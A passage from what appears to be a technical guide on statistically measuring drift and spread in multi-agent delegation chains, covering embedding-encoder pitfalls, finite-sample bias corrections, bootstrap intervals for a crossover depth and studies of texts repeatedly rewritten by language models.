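Formatting is easier to control. Stripping headings, bullets and bold type from every brief before embedding it shows how much of B² they caused. A change in how a number is written can also register as movement. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that encoders treat "8%" and "0.08" differently.

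Truncation can cut off the end of a brief. Encoders accept a limited number of tokens (words or word parts), and some software discards the rest without warning. If a brief grows until its list of restrictions falls past the limit, later changes to that list won't change the vector. The experimenter should count tokens before embedding and split long briefs into sections with separate vectors.

### Small words that reverse a task

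Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested whether cosine similarity could tell these cases apart. A drift check from a working system was supposed to flag any rewrite whose cosine with the original fell below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 edits that broke the meaning, whose cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in one instruction gave a cosine of 0.9608.

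A stricter threshold would not have fixed the check, because faithful rewrites had cosines from 0.869 to 0.993. Frias measures the overlap between harmful edits and faithful rewrites by AUROC, which here is the chance that a harmful edit moves the vector further than a faithful rewrite does. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit | AUROC, first set of texts | AUROC, separately written set |
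|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| A constraint disappears | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| A negation is added or removed | 0.433 | 0.442 |

For delegation, the first three rows matter most. They include the kinds of change in the chip-shortage example, where a ban disappeared and "ten" became "ten or more". Recalibrating the cosines with an increasing function, such as one fitted by isotonic regression, can't help, because it never reverses the order of two pairs.

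Encoders also handle numbers poorly in other tests. Deng and colleagues gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, 20% or 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question in 54% of cases on average, when guessing would give 50%. They did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit integers. The test requires the encoder to represent which number satisfies a condition, so an encoder could fail even if its vector moves when a number changes, because the vector may move in a direction that has little to do with the number's size.

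Embedding models sometimes place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer, and the ninth gave a tie. Over a larger set of sentence pairs, encoders did better when the pairs were close in meaning. For pairs that people had rated as almost equivalent, a sentence was closer to the other sentence in the pair than to its own negation in 77% of cases.

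Frias shows that comparing negations with paraphrases is an unfair test of whether embeddings capture negation, because a negated sentence keeps most of the original's words and a paraphrase doesn't. Frias initially reported that reversals moved embeddings 2.6 to 10.3 times less than paraphrases, but withdrew the claim after finding the same flaw in it. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved embeddings further than paraphrases in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, but the encoder in the working system stayed near chance. There were only ten pairs in each condition and one annotator.

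Changes of wording may well move an embedding more than a reversal of meaning does, which biases the comparison of drift with diffusion. Suppose that every chain changes "withhold" to "administer" and also rewords the rest of the brief in its own way. The reversal's cosine of 0.9608 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.078. If the rewording adds 0.262, the squared distance for the least similar of Frias's faithful rewrites, and scatters evenly, then B² is about 0.078 and V about 0.262. The embeddings would suggest mostly random variation, even though every run makes the same error of giving the drug to the wrong patients.

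### Checking an encoder before using it

The experimenter can test encoders on texts with known changes before looking at the chains.

1. **Use at least three encoders from different families.** If they put the crossover at depths 8, 15 and 40, the result depends on the encoder and the report should give all three. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all nine encoder configurations in Frias's audit responded strongly to wording.
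2. **Measure unrelated texts.** Briefs for other tasks are better than random web pages, since they have a similar style and length. Their average distance gives the scale, and their B²/V shows what complete forgetting looks like. *CASE* (2025) offers a quick check for crowding: plot the cosine of each text with the average vector and see whether the values pile up near 1.
3. **Make edits of a fixed size.** The size should be the number of requirements changed, such as one, two or four out of ten. Choosing edits by embedding distance would assume what the test is supposed to establish.
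4. **Separate meaning from wording.** Frias's design gives each original four partners: same meaning in similar words, same meaning in different words, opposite meaning in similar words, and opposite meaning in different words. A usable encoder should place the opposites further away within each level of word overlap.
5. **Create artificial drift and diffusion.** Take 30 neutral paraphrases of one brief and delete the same requirement from all of them. B² from the unedited average should rise and V should hardly change. Then delete a different requirement from each paraphrase, as far as the number of requirements allows. Now V should rise by more than B².

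Two published papers provide examples of the third and fourth steps. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) uses five kinds of edit whose average distance from the original instruction ranges from about 0.07 to 0.36, which helps show whether an encoder responds gradually or only to large changes. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) tests 210 pairs, including closely matched paraphrases and minimal changes of meaning, such as replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" in a question about cats.

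Someone other than the first test set's author should write a second one. Frias tried to repair the drift check by combining cosine with word overlap. The combined check was fitted on other texts, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on harmful and faithful edits) was 0.750 on the first set of drift-check texts but only 0.533 on the second, which was written in a separate session. Cao's remedy gives more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases. Weighted squared distances still split into B² and V, but weights fitted to one set of briefs may likewise fail on another.

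### Does displacement predict changed outcomes?

An encoder could pass all these tests and still measure differences that don't affect the work. The last check is whether briefs further from the reference produce different results more often.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) is the closest large test, although it studied edits to the questions given to single agents, not handoffs. It compared changes in wording (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes in presentation (sentence order, layout or an irrelevant extra sentence). All the edits were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. The study used 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 edited versions across 68 cells, each a combination of a model, a set of questions and a way of running the agent.

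For each edited question, Zhang and Guo recorded whether the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original. They then matched the rewording and presentation edits by size. Rewording still changed answers 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation edits did, and the difference was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. When they repeated the matching with four measures of size, including the cosine distance between embeddings, the gap stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

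Two edited texts at the same embedding distance can therefore have quite different chances of changing the outcome, so distance alone is not enough to predict it. Distance may still help predict outcomes within one kind of edit, but a comparison matched on distance can't show this because it removes the differences in distance. The finding also complicates the use of neutral paraphrases as a reference, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can still change what an agent does.

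The average gap is less general than 64 out of 68 suggests. It falls to 11.1 points without the Qwen models, which implies an average of about 40 points across the 20 Qwen cells. A small Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases, and another Qwen model judged whether they kept the meaning. When a judge from a different family reassessed a sample of decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells. On average, there was no gap for weak models and difficult mathematics. On a new model, the gap was 1.08 points in the conditions where Zhang and Guo expected one. Each edited version was compared with a single original run, so some changed answers may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

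Studies of models' internal representations also give mixed results. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found that models whose representations changed more deeply under different instructions also produced more varied text, with a rank correlation of 0.761 across 17 models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the ends of prompts without changing their content, and found that distance in the model's internal activations did not reliably predict how harmful the answers became. The second result is closer to what a chain experiment needs because it compares edits within a model rather than different models. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewrites that kept the meaning sometimes shifted internal representations more than edits that changed it. None of these studies used a separate sentence encoder, so they can't replace a test of the encoder.

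In the delegation experiment, this test takes fairly little extra work because the briefs are stored. For each of the 20 tasks, the 30 briefs at depth 12 can be split into the 15 nearest the reference and the 15 farthest from it, and the pass rates of the two halves compared across all tasks. With two executions per brief, each half has 600 results. The difference in pass rates would have a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points if the results were independent, but the margin would be wider in practice because executions of the same brief tend to agree. Splitting within tasks matters because difficult tasks might also have briefs that move further.

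If the farther briefs do not fail more often, a crossover in the embeddings shows how the text changes but provides little evidence about the task. The experimenter should then base conclusions about the task on B² and V from the test results. Even if the farther briefs fail more often, the experimenter still needs to check the deliberate edits separately, because a brief in which a shared "must" has become "should" could be among the nearest 15 in every task.

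## How are drift, spread and the crossover depth estimated from a limited number of chains?

With only a few chains, the squared length of their average displacement overstates B², because the mean of a small sample rarely matches the true mean. This makes drift appear to overtake diffusion too early. The average error, V/N, is easy to subtract, but the corrected estimate is still noisy, and so is any crossover depth calculated from it.

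### The finite-sample correction

Let B² and V now stand for the true values, which only an unlimited number of chains would reveal exactly. Write yᵢ = xᵢ − x₀ for the displacement of chain i at a given depth, ȳ for the average of the N displacements, and μ for the true mean displacement, so that B² = ‖μ‖². The average ȳ misses μ by a random error with a mean squared length of V/N. This error averages zero, so its product with μ does too, and

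average of ‖ȳ‖² = B² + V/N.

With a constant push of m = 0.02 and noise of s = 0.08 per step, B² is 0.0064 and V is 0.0256 at depth 4. With five chains, the naive estimate of B² averages 0.0115, which is too high by V/N = 0.0051 and almost twice the true value.

To correct this, the experimenter first estimates V with a divisor of N − 1, because chains lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one:

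V̂ = (‖y₁ − ȳ‖² + … + ‖y_N − ȳ‖²)/(N − 1).

The corrected estimate of B² is then

B̂² = ‖ȳ‖² − V̂/N.

Averaging the inner products yᵢ·yⱼ over all pairs of different chains gives exactly the same number. The inner product of two independent chains averages μ·μ = B², while that of a chain with itself averages B² + V. ‖ȳ‖² is the average of all N² inner products, so its expected excess over B² comes entirely from the N products of a chain with itself.

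In the opening example, the shifted pipeline had displacements of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. Its naive B² is 16 and V̂ is 8/4 = 2, so B̂² = 16 − 2/5 = 15.6. For the scattered pipeline, the naive B² is 0 and V̂ is 22, so B̂² = 0 − 22/5 = −4.4. An unbiased estimate of a squared length must sometimes be negative when the true value is near zero, even though the squared length itself cannot be. Replacing negative estimates with zero before averaging over tasks brings back the upward error.

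The pairwise form comes from *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010). Their test compares the means of two groups and leaves out the product of each observation with itself. An earlier test by Bai and Saranadasa kept those products and subtracted an estimate of their size.

The two-group version suits finished work, where the reference is the average result at depth 0. That average is also noisy, so the squared distance between the two averages is too large by V/N + V₀/N₀, where V₀ and N₀ are the spread and number of runs at depth 0. For a test that passes 60% of the time at both depths, with 30 runs at each, the uncorrected B² averages 0.016 even though the pass rate has not changed.

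Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reduced baseline noise differently in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, which tested a coding agent on repeatedly paraphrased instructions. They ran each original task 12 times and used the majority result as the reference. However, a majority vote discards the pass rate. If the agent passes 7 of the 12 runs, the reference is a pass, and the agent will disagree with it in about 42% of later runs even if its pass rate stays at 58%.

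### How the error moves the crossover

Suppose an experimenter compares the uncorrected ‖ȳ‖² with V̂. Under a constant push, the two curves cross on average where k²m² + ks²/N = ks², which gives

k = (1 − 1/N)s²/m².

With five chains, the estimated crossover is at 12.8 handoffs instead of 16. If the spread is also computed by dividing by N, as the exact identity for a sample requires, it is too small, and the estimated crossover drops to (1 − 2/N)s²/m² = 9.6. In an experiment with 12 handoffs per chain, this second error would put the crossover within the measured range when the true one lies beyond it. With 30 chains, the two estimates are 15.5 and 14.9.

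The correction hardly affects published results with many runs. Hägele and colleagues used 30 runs per coding task and no correction, so on average their estimate of squared bias is V/30 too high and their estimate of variance V/30 too low. A true variance share of 60% would be estimated as 58%. For multiple-choice questions, the 30 answers came from ten random sets of worked examples, with three answers per set. Answers that share examples aren't fully independent, so with squared error the squared bias estimate is too high by between V/30 and V/10. In both cases the correction would raise the share of error due to variance.

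The correction matters most for single steps. If an experimenter runs 20 continuations of one stored brief for one handoff, the squared mean step averages m² + s²/20 = 0.0004 + 0.00032 = 0.00072, nearly double the true value of 0.0004.

### How precise the estimate is

Li (2022), in *Finite Sample t-Tests for High-Dimensional Means*, gives the variance of the corrected estimate for N independent vectors:

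2tr(Σ²)/(N(N − 1)) + 4μᵀΣμ/N.

Σ is the covariance matrix of the chains' positions at the chosen depth. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, which add up to V. tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared entries of Σ and depends on how many directions the scatter occupies. If the scatter is equal in d directions and zero in all others, tr(Σ²) = V²/d. μᵀΣμ is B² times the variance along the direction of drift, or B²V/d if the drift lies in one of those d directions.

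Without drift, only the tr(Σ²) term remains, and the standard error falls roughly as 1/N. With drift, the other term eventually becomes the larger one as N grows, and the standard error falls only as 1/√N. If the scatter is equal in every direction, the drift term is larger once B²/V exceeds 1/(2(N − 1)), which is 1/8 for five chains. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing* (2015) likewise notes that the faster rate can persist in high dimensions even when the shift is real.

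At depth 4 in the example, with d = 10, the standard error of B̂² is 0.0044 for five chains and 0.0015 for thirty. The true B² is 0.0064, so five chains give only a rough estimate.

The value of d has to come from a pilot, and five or ten chains can give a badly wrong estimate. *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) warns that the sample covariance matrix gives a poor estimate of tr(Σ²) in high dimensions. For example, if normally distributed scatter is equal in 100 directions, five chains would give a d of about 4, because five points can spread out in at most four directions. A better method takes four different chains, calculates (x₁ − x₂)·(x₃ − x₄), squares it and divides by 4. The average over many such groups estimates tr(Σ²) without that error. Chen and Qin solve the same problem by subtracting from each pair of observations a mean calculated without that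 pair.

### Detectable drift and dominant drift

Drift can be easy to detect long before it exceeds diffusion. It is detectable once B̂² is clearly above zero. Showing that it exceeds diffusion requires B̂² − V̂ to be clearly above zero, and this difference is noisier than B̂² alone because V̂ varies too.

The table shows the depth from which each result becomes likely in the example with m = 0.02 and s = 0.08, where the true crossover is at depth 16. It assumes normally distributed scatter, equal in d directions, and drift along one of them. "Likely" means that the true difference is 2.5 standard errors, so a one-sided test at the 5% level has roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

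| Directions with scatter (d) | Chains (N) | Drift detectable from depth | Drift shown to exceed diffusion from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 37 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 23 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 22 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 18 |

With ten directions, thirty chains are enough to detect drift at depth 2, but not to show reliably that it dominates until depth 23. An experiment with 12 handoffs would often detect significant drift in every row of this table, but none of its chains would reach the crossover depth.

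In one of Li's simulations, 30 vectors had 400 coordinates each, with a small shift in 36 of the coordinates. The test detected the shift 99% of the time when B² was 1.4% of V, and 29% of the time when B² was a quarter as large. Li also shows that the test loses power when the shift is weak and confined to few coordinates. A dropped requirement may appear in an embedding as this kind of shift, so a checklist or an axis chosen in advance could detect it with fewer chains.

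Small samples need a suitable significance test as well as the correction. Li divides B̂² by a standard error computed from the variation among the pairwise products, and compares the result to a t-distribution with N(N − 1)/2 − 1 degrees of freedom. In simulations with four vectors and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, this test gave rates of 4.0–6.8%, while a one-sample version of Chen and Qin's test gave 11–15%. With 30 vectors, the two tests hardly differed.

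Li's test assumes that the scatter isn't concentrated in a few directions, and an encoder with a dominant coordinate breaks that assumption. The experimenter can then multiply each displacement by +1 or −1 at random and recalculate B̂², many times over. If the scatter is symmetric and there is no drift, the original value should look like one of the recalculated ones. This test needs at least six chains, because five allow only 16 different results and so can't produce a p-value below 1/16.

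### Several tasks

Pooling tasks can make drift look like diffusion. If every run of one task requests four extra suppliers and every run of another task requests four fewer, the mean over both tasks is zero and the pooled spread is 16, even though each task's outcome is predictable.

To avoid this, the experimenter measures each chain from its own task's starting point and splits the mean squared displacement into three parts. The shared shift is the squared length of the average displacement over all tasks. The task-specific shift is the average squared distance between a task's own mean displacement and that overall average. The rest is scatter within tasks. Averages of inner products over different kinds of pairs give all three:

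| Pairs | What the average inner product estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each chain with itself | Shared shift + task-specific shift + scatter | 0.036 |
| Different chains, same task | Shared shift + task-specific shift | 0.010 |
| Chains from different tasks | Shared shift | 0.004 |

Subtracting neighbouring rows gives a scatter of 0.026, a task-specific shift of 0.006 and a shared shift of 0.004. If these are the values at depth 4 and every task has a constant push with independent noise, B² within tasks overtakes V at about depth 10.4. The pooled data have no crossover at any depth, because the task-specific shifts act like the private pushes described earlier and are larger than the shared shift.

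The within-task comparison shows whether repeated runs of the same job would make the same mistake, so Hägele and colleagues are right to calculate bias and variance for each question before adding them up. The shared shift is useful for correcting the handoff instruction once for all tasks. Unit tests can't measure it, because each task has its own tests and there are no common coordinates to average.

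Uncertainty should be estimated from differences between tasks. Raj and colleagues do this by calculating a pairwise statistic for each task, averaging it across tasks, and computing the standard error from its variation. They compare an agent's action sequences under original and altered instructions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. Their calculation also leaves out each run's product with itself. If the inner product measures similarity, this distance is the corrected squared distance between the two means. With other similarity measures, it may also respond to a change in spread, so a significant result doesn't establish drift.

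Their test of whether outputs are perfectly consistent is less useful. If all outputs agree, every pairwise score is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the test statistic is zero divided by zero. A single disagreement rules out perfect consistency without a test.

With a fixed total number of chains, adding tasks usually helps more than adding chains per task. Suppose the ratio B²/V at depth 4 averages 0.25 across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, V is the same for every task, and d is 10. With 600 chains, the standard error of the average ratio is about 0.026 for 20 tasks with 30 chains each and 0.019 for 60 tasks with 10 each. Using 120 tasks with five chains each reduces it only to 0.018, and five chains give an imprecise estimate for any individual task.

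### Two ways to estimate the crossover depth

The direct method calculates B̂² and V̂ at each measured depth, averages them over tasks, and finds where the curves cross. It assumes no growth law, but it relies mostly on the few depths near the crossing. In the example with d = 10, B²/V rises by only 1/16 per handoff, so noise at depth 16 typically moves the estimated crossing by about 2.3 handoffs with 30 chains from one task and about 6.4 with five chains.

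The other method fits a growth law to all depths. If the push is constant and the noise is independent, every handoff gives a separate observation of the noise, so 30 chains of 12 handoffs give 360 observations for estimating s². The push is harder to estimate because, when the noise is also normally distributed, measuring intermediate depths adds no information about the push beyond each chain's final displacement. The estimate of m² is B̂² at the last depth K divided by K², and the estimate of the crossover depth is ŝ²/m̂².

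The fitted estimate of the crossover depth is more precise than the direct one if the growth law is right. If chains keep private directions or move towards an attractor, the fit can give a precise value for a crossover that doesn't exist. It should therefore be reported with plots of V̂/k and B̂²/k², which should both be flat if the push is constant. Neighbouring points on these plots come from the same chains, so a smooth curve is weak evidence for the model.

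A stricter check is to fit the model to depths 1–8 and predict depths 9–12 before looking at them. Unless at least one such prediction succeeds, an experiment that ends at depth 12 should be reported as "no crossover by depth 12" rather than "a crossover at depth 16". Even a successful prediction supports only a modest extrapolation, because an attractor further away may not yet have had a visible effect.

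The experimenter also needs a rule for curves that cross more than once, such as those with a large restyling shift at the first call. One option is to define k* as the crossing after which B̂² stays above V̂ at all remaining measured depths, and to report any earlier crossings separately.

### Intervals for the crossover depth

A bootstrap shows how much k* might change in a repeat of the experiment. It creates artificial datasets by drawing from the real one:

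1. Draw 20 tasks from the 20 in the experiment, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, draw 30 of its chains with replacement. Each chain brings its positions at all depths.
3. Calculate B̂² and V̂ at every depth and find k*.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times.

Drawing positions separately at each depth would break up the chains and make the noise look independent from one depth to the next. A fitted growth law would then seem more certain than it is.

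The bootstrap can also reintroduce the error that the correction removed. A resample usually contains several copies of the same chain, and the inner product of a chain with its copy includes V, just as the product of a chain with itself does. With five chains per task, the bootstrapped curves in the constant-push example would centre on a crossover at 9.6 instead of 16. Using only pairs of different original chains prevents this. B² is then the average inner product over these pairs, and V is half their average squared distance. Estimating the shared shift also requires excluding pairs from two copies of the same task.

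Resampling both tasks and chains makes the interval slightly too wide, because differences between the tasks' estimates already include noise from their chains. Resampling only tasks is a useful check. With only a handful of tasks, neither interval is reliable.

Some resamples will have no crossing within the measured depths. Suppose that 5% cross by depth 9, 60% by depth 12 and the other 40% not at all. The experimenter should report a lower limit of about 9, no upper limit, and the 40% of resamples without a crossing. Discarding these resamples would end the interval at depth 12 and make the estimate look much more precise than the data allow. The 40% measures how unstable the estimate is, not the probability that no crossover exists. The experimenter should also separately count the resamples in which B̂² exceeds V̂ from depth 1 onwards.

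### Rare large errors

One failed chain can distort both estimates. Suppose a sixth run of the shifted pipeline produces a request for 100 suppliers, making the displacements 2, 4, 4, 4, 6 and 90. B̂² jumps from 15.6 to 130.4, and V̂ from 2 to about 1,234. The pipeline's error now appears to be almost entirely diffusion, even though five of the six chains still make nearly the same error.

That result is correct. If a fraction p of chains makes the same jump of length L and the others don't move, B² is p²L² and V is p(1 − p)L², so a rare error counts mostly as spread even if it is identical every time. But the two numbers don't show that the typical chain and the failed chain have different problems.

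The median displacement in the example is 4, with or without the sixth chain. For vectors, the equivalent is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total unsquared distance to all chains. Another option is a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the most distant chains. Both describe the typical chain better than the mean does, but mean squared displacement does not split exactly into B² and V when either replaces the mean.

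A robust centre also has random error, which makes its squared displacement too large in small samples. Subtracting V̂/N doesn't correct this exactly. The experimenter can instead split the chains into two random halves, find the centre of each half, and take the inner product of the two displacements from the start. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they add nothing on average. Averaging the result over many random splits reduces the noise.

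Li's test kept its false-positive rate between 4.3% and 6.9% when the simulated noise had heavy tails. This suggests that the test tolerates unusual values in individual coordinates. But the simulated coordinates were independent of one another, so the result may not extend to a chain that does the wrong task, which moves many coordinates at once.

Deleting such chains would be a mistake, because a rare failure may be the most serious one. It is better to report B² and V for all chains, and again without the chains beyond a distance fixed in advance, along with the number excluded and what went wrong in them. Recalculating k* with each chain left out in turn also shows whether the result depends on a single chain.

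Robust methods don't help with a failure that never appears in the sample. If an error affects 1% of runs, a sample of 30 chains has a 74% chance of missing it entirely, and about 300 chains are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Drift and noise as functions of position

B² and V describe where the chains are at each depth. Another approach is to estimate how the next handoff will change a brief in a given state. The local drift at position x is the average next step from x, and the local noise is the scatter of those steps.

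With a single scored property, this can be done by hand. Suppose that briefs of about 400 words lose an average of 100 words at the next handoff, with a standard deviation of 80, while briefs of about 200 words lose an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 30. A straight line through the two averages reaches zero at about 178 words, which suggests an attractor there, and its slope of −0.45 means that each handoff keeps 55% of the remaining distance. The noise is also smaller for short briefs, so a formula with constant noise would be wrong. The fit uses every handoff, including those from chains that ended early.

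Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) did this in many dimensions in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*. They studied single models reasoning rather than delegation, so a step in their data is one sentence. After each sentence they recorded the model's final-layer hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes its next word. Eight older open-weight models produced about 9,800 trajectories, with roughly 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps in total, or about four per trajectory.

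The hidden states have thousands of dimensions, too many for a fit of this kind. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore kept the 40 directions with the most variance, which they say hold about half of the total. (An appendix gives 0.50 as the square root of the discarded share of the variance, which would mean that the 40 directions hold 75%.) The fitted model leaves out any drift in the discarded directions.

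They began with a single linear rule that predicts the next state from the current one, and it explained about 51% of the variance. The errors formed clusters, so they fitted four regimes, each with its own drift and noise:

next state = current state + V₄₀(M x + b) + noise.

Here x is the current position in the 40 directions, the matrix V₄₀ converts those coordinates back to the full space, and M and b describe the drift. M, b and the size of the noise depend on the regime, and the trajectory switches between regimes at random with estimated probabilities.

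This model explained 68% of the variance on held-out trajectories according to the main text and 74% according to the table of simplified versions. A version with one regime explained 58%. A version in which each regime had a constant drift that did not depend on the current position explained only 35%, so constant drift describes at least these data poorly.

Even a random walk with no drift has a predictable next position, because each position is close to the last. High predictability therefore doesn't imply strong drift. How well a model predicts the step itself is a better test.

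Carson and Reisizadeh also removed small steps before fitting, to get cleaner trajectories. In a chain experiment, this would discard most of the evidence about chains that have settled near an attractor and make both drift and noise look larger than they are.

The fitted rules transferred poorly to other models. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics explained 73% of the variance there and 65% on a different set of questions, but only 48% for Mistral-7B on the same mathematics. A delegation experiment would therefore need separate rules for each model, and probably for each kind of task. Pooling tasks with different attractors can also distort the estimated pull, because a brief's position then partly reflects which task it came from.

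Local drift differs from B². Two chains in different regimes can each follow a strong local drift and end up far apart, which counts as spread. In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of two models and measured belief in a false claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, over about 50 sentences. Most trajectories ended near 0 or 1. If 40% of the runs on one topic ended at 1 and the rest at 0, B² measured from 0 would be 0.16 and V would be 0.24, even though each run drifted strongly towards its final belief.

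To get B² and V from a fitted model of this kind, the experimenter simulates many chains from the same start and calculates both at each depth. Any extrapolation of k* requires testing the simulated curves against real chains at depths left out of the fit. Carson and Reisizadeh compared simulated and real final beliefs and found no significant difference (p > 0.3), but that checks only the end of the trajectory, not the growth of B² and V along it.

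Delegation experiments will rarely have enough data to fit a model in 40 dimensions. A single linear rule in 40 dimensions has 40 × 41 = 1,640 coefficients, and four regimes have 6,560, not counting the noise parameters. The 7,200 handoffs in the earlier design come from only 20 tasks, so they contain much less information than 7,200 independent handoffs would. It is more realistic to start with two or three scored properties, such as length, scope and the number of surviving requirements.

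## Do chains that repeatedly rewrite a text converge or scatter?

When a model repeatedly rewrites a text, the text usually settles. Within a few rounds, the changes become small or the text starts to alternate between two versions. Texts that began with different tones also grow more alike. But repeated runs from the same starting text may still settle on different results, in which case V is large even though every chain looks stable.

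Of the four main studies, only one ran several chains from each text:

| Study | Evidence about drift | Evidence about spread |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Shifts in tone, difficulty and length | Five chains per text, but the main analysis pools them with chains from other texts |
| Wang and colleagues | Alternation within each chain | Variety among the candidates for the next step, but no replicate chains |
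| Mohamed and colleagues | Average loss of accuracy, without a direction | None, with one chain per document |
| Tacheny | Distance of one chain from its start | None, with one chain per instruction |

All four studied rewriting, not delegation, so nobody carried out a task from the final text.

### Texts with different starting points

Perez and colleagues started from 20 human texts: five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Each chain used one of six models and one of three instructions, which were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They ran five chains of 50 calls for every combination of text, model and instruction, producing 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and four open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. All date from 2024 or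 earlier, so the numbers are out of date for current models.

Software scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. One starting text was an angry message in which a Vietnam veteran called the reader an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of "continue" with GPT-3.5, it had become a tribute to a dead friend. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

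As described earlier, Perez and colleagues found attractors by fitting a straight line, with intercept I and slope b, that predicts the final score from the initial one. They fitted one line to the 100 chains for each model, instruction and property. For a text that starts at score p, the line predicts a displacement of

I + bp − p = (1 − b)(I/(1 − b) − p).

The strength, 1 − b, is therefore the fraction of the distance to the attractor that the chain covers. Suppose positivity has an attractor at 0.5 with a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −0.7 should then rise by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which gives a B² of about 0.52. A text that starts at 0.5 should not drift. If the starting texts lie evenly on both sides of the attractor, their average shift is zero however strong the attractor is.

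Attraction was stronger when the instructions were looser. Its strength for "continue" was 0.22 to 0.42 higher than for "rephrase" and 0.08 to 0.28 higher than for "take inspiration" (95% intervals). A follow-up with Llama 3 8B varied the permitted changes from "very minor" to "radical", and strength again increased as larger changes were allowed, for every property except length. Part of the effect of "continue" comes from the task itself, because each agent passed on only its new text, so the original was no longer in the chain after the first call.

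Toxicity had the strongest attractors, with a strength 0.24 to 0.47 higher than length's. These intervals all come from the same 20 texts, but a repeat with 100 texts and one model gave similar strengths and positions.

The intervals for the attractors' positions are less useful. The statistical model assumed that the choice of language model or instruction shifts a position by roughly one unit, whether the scale runs from 0 to 1 or counts characters. For length and difficulty, the published intervals are about 5.5 units wide, which is what that assumption alone would produce. The analysis found no significant difference between language models in the position for length, but it was very unlikely to detect one, and the raw distributions moved in opposite directions.

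Perez and colleagues checked their method by fitting the lines to only the first 10 generations and comparing the predicted attractors with the texts at generation 50. They judged by eye that the texts had moved towards the predicted positions. The strengths from the 10-generation and 50-generation fits aren't comparable, because texts cover less of the distance to the attractor in 10 generations than in 50. If each generation leaves 95% of the remaining distance, the strength is 0.40 after 10 generations and 0.92 after 50.

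A weak attractor's position is also hard to estimate. With an intercept of 0.05, raising the slope from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the attractor from 0.5 to 1.0. In the 10-generation check, one predicted attractor lay outside the plotted range.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. The starting texts already covered a wide range of scores, so on a bounded scale such as toxicity, the final scores could not spread much further and a slope above 1 was hardly possible. Random error in the initial scores also lowers the slope, because an unusually high first score tends to be followed by a lower one even if rewriting does not pull the text toward an attractor.

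### Why a strong attractor can hide a large spread

Attractor strength measures how little the final score depends on the initial score, not whether replicate chains agree. Suppose every chain ends with a positivity of 0.5, whatever the starting text. The slope is zero, the position is 0.5, the strength is 1 and V is zero. If each chain instead ends at 0 or 1 with equal probability, again whatever the starting text, the fitted line is the same on average, with the same position and strength, but V is 0.25.

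The scatter of the chains around the line doesn't give V either, because the pooled data mix differences between texts with differences between seeds.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether 50 calls change a text in ways that one call doesn't. At each generation, they compared the distribution of the 100 scores with the distribution after the first call, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In most cases the p-values fell along the chain, more often for the looser instructions. The result of a single call is therefore a poor predictor of what a chain will do. For one starting text, for example, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first call, but after nine calls Llama's was much less toxic.

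This test can't separate B² from V. The distribution could change because all the texts shift or because they scatter. It could also stay the same while every text drifts, for instance if cheerful texts became gloomy and gloomy ones cheerful. The p-values are also only a rough guide, since the test treats 100 scores from 20 texts as independent.

One episode suggests that chains can spread apart in sudden jumps. In a "continue" chain with Mistral 7B, the number of hashtags in the text rose from 12 to 283 in a single generation. By generation 45, the text consisted only of hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues filtered out the hashtags before the main analysis and discussed them separately. Filtering makes the typical chain easier to see, but it also removes part of V if the jumps happen at different depths in different chains.

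### Chains that settle or cycle

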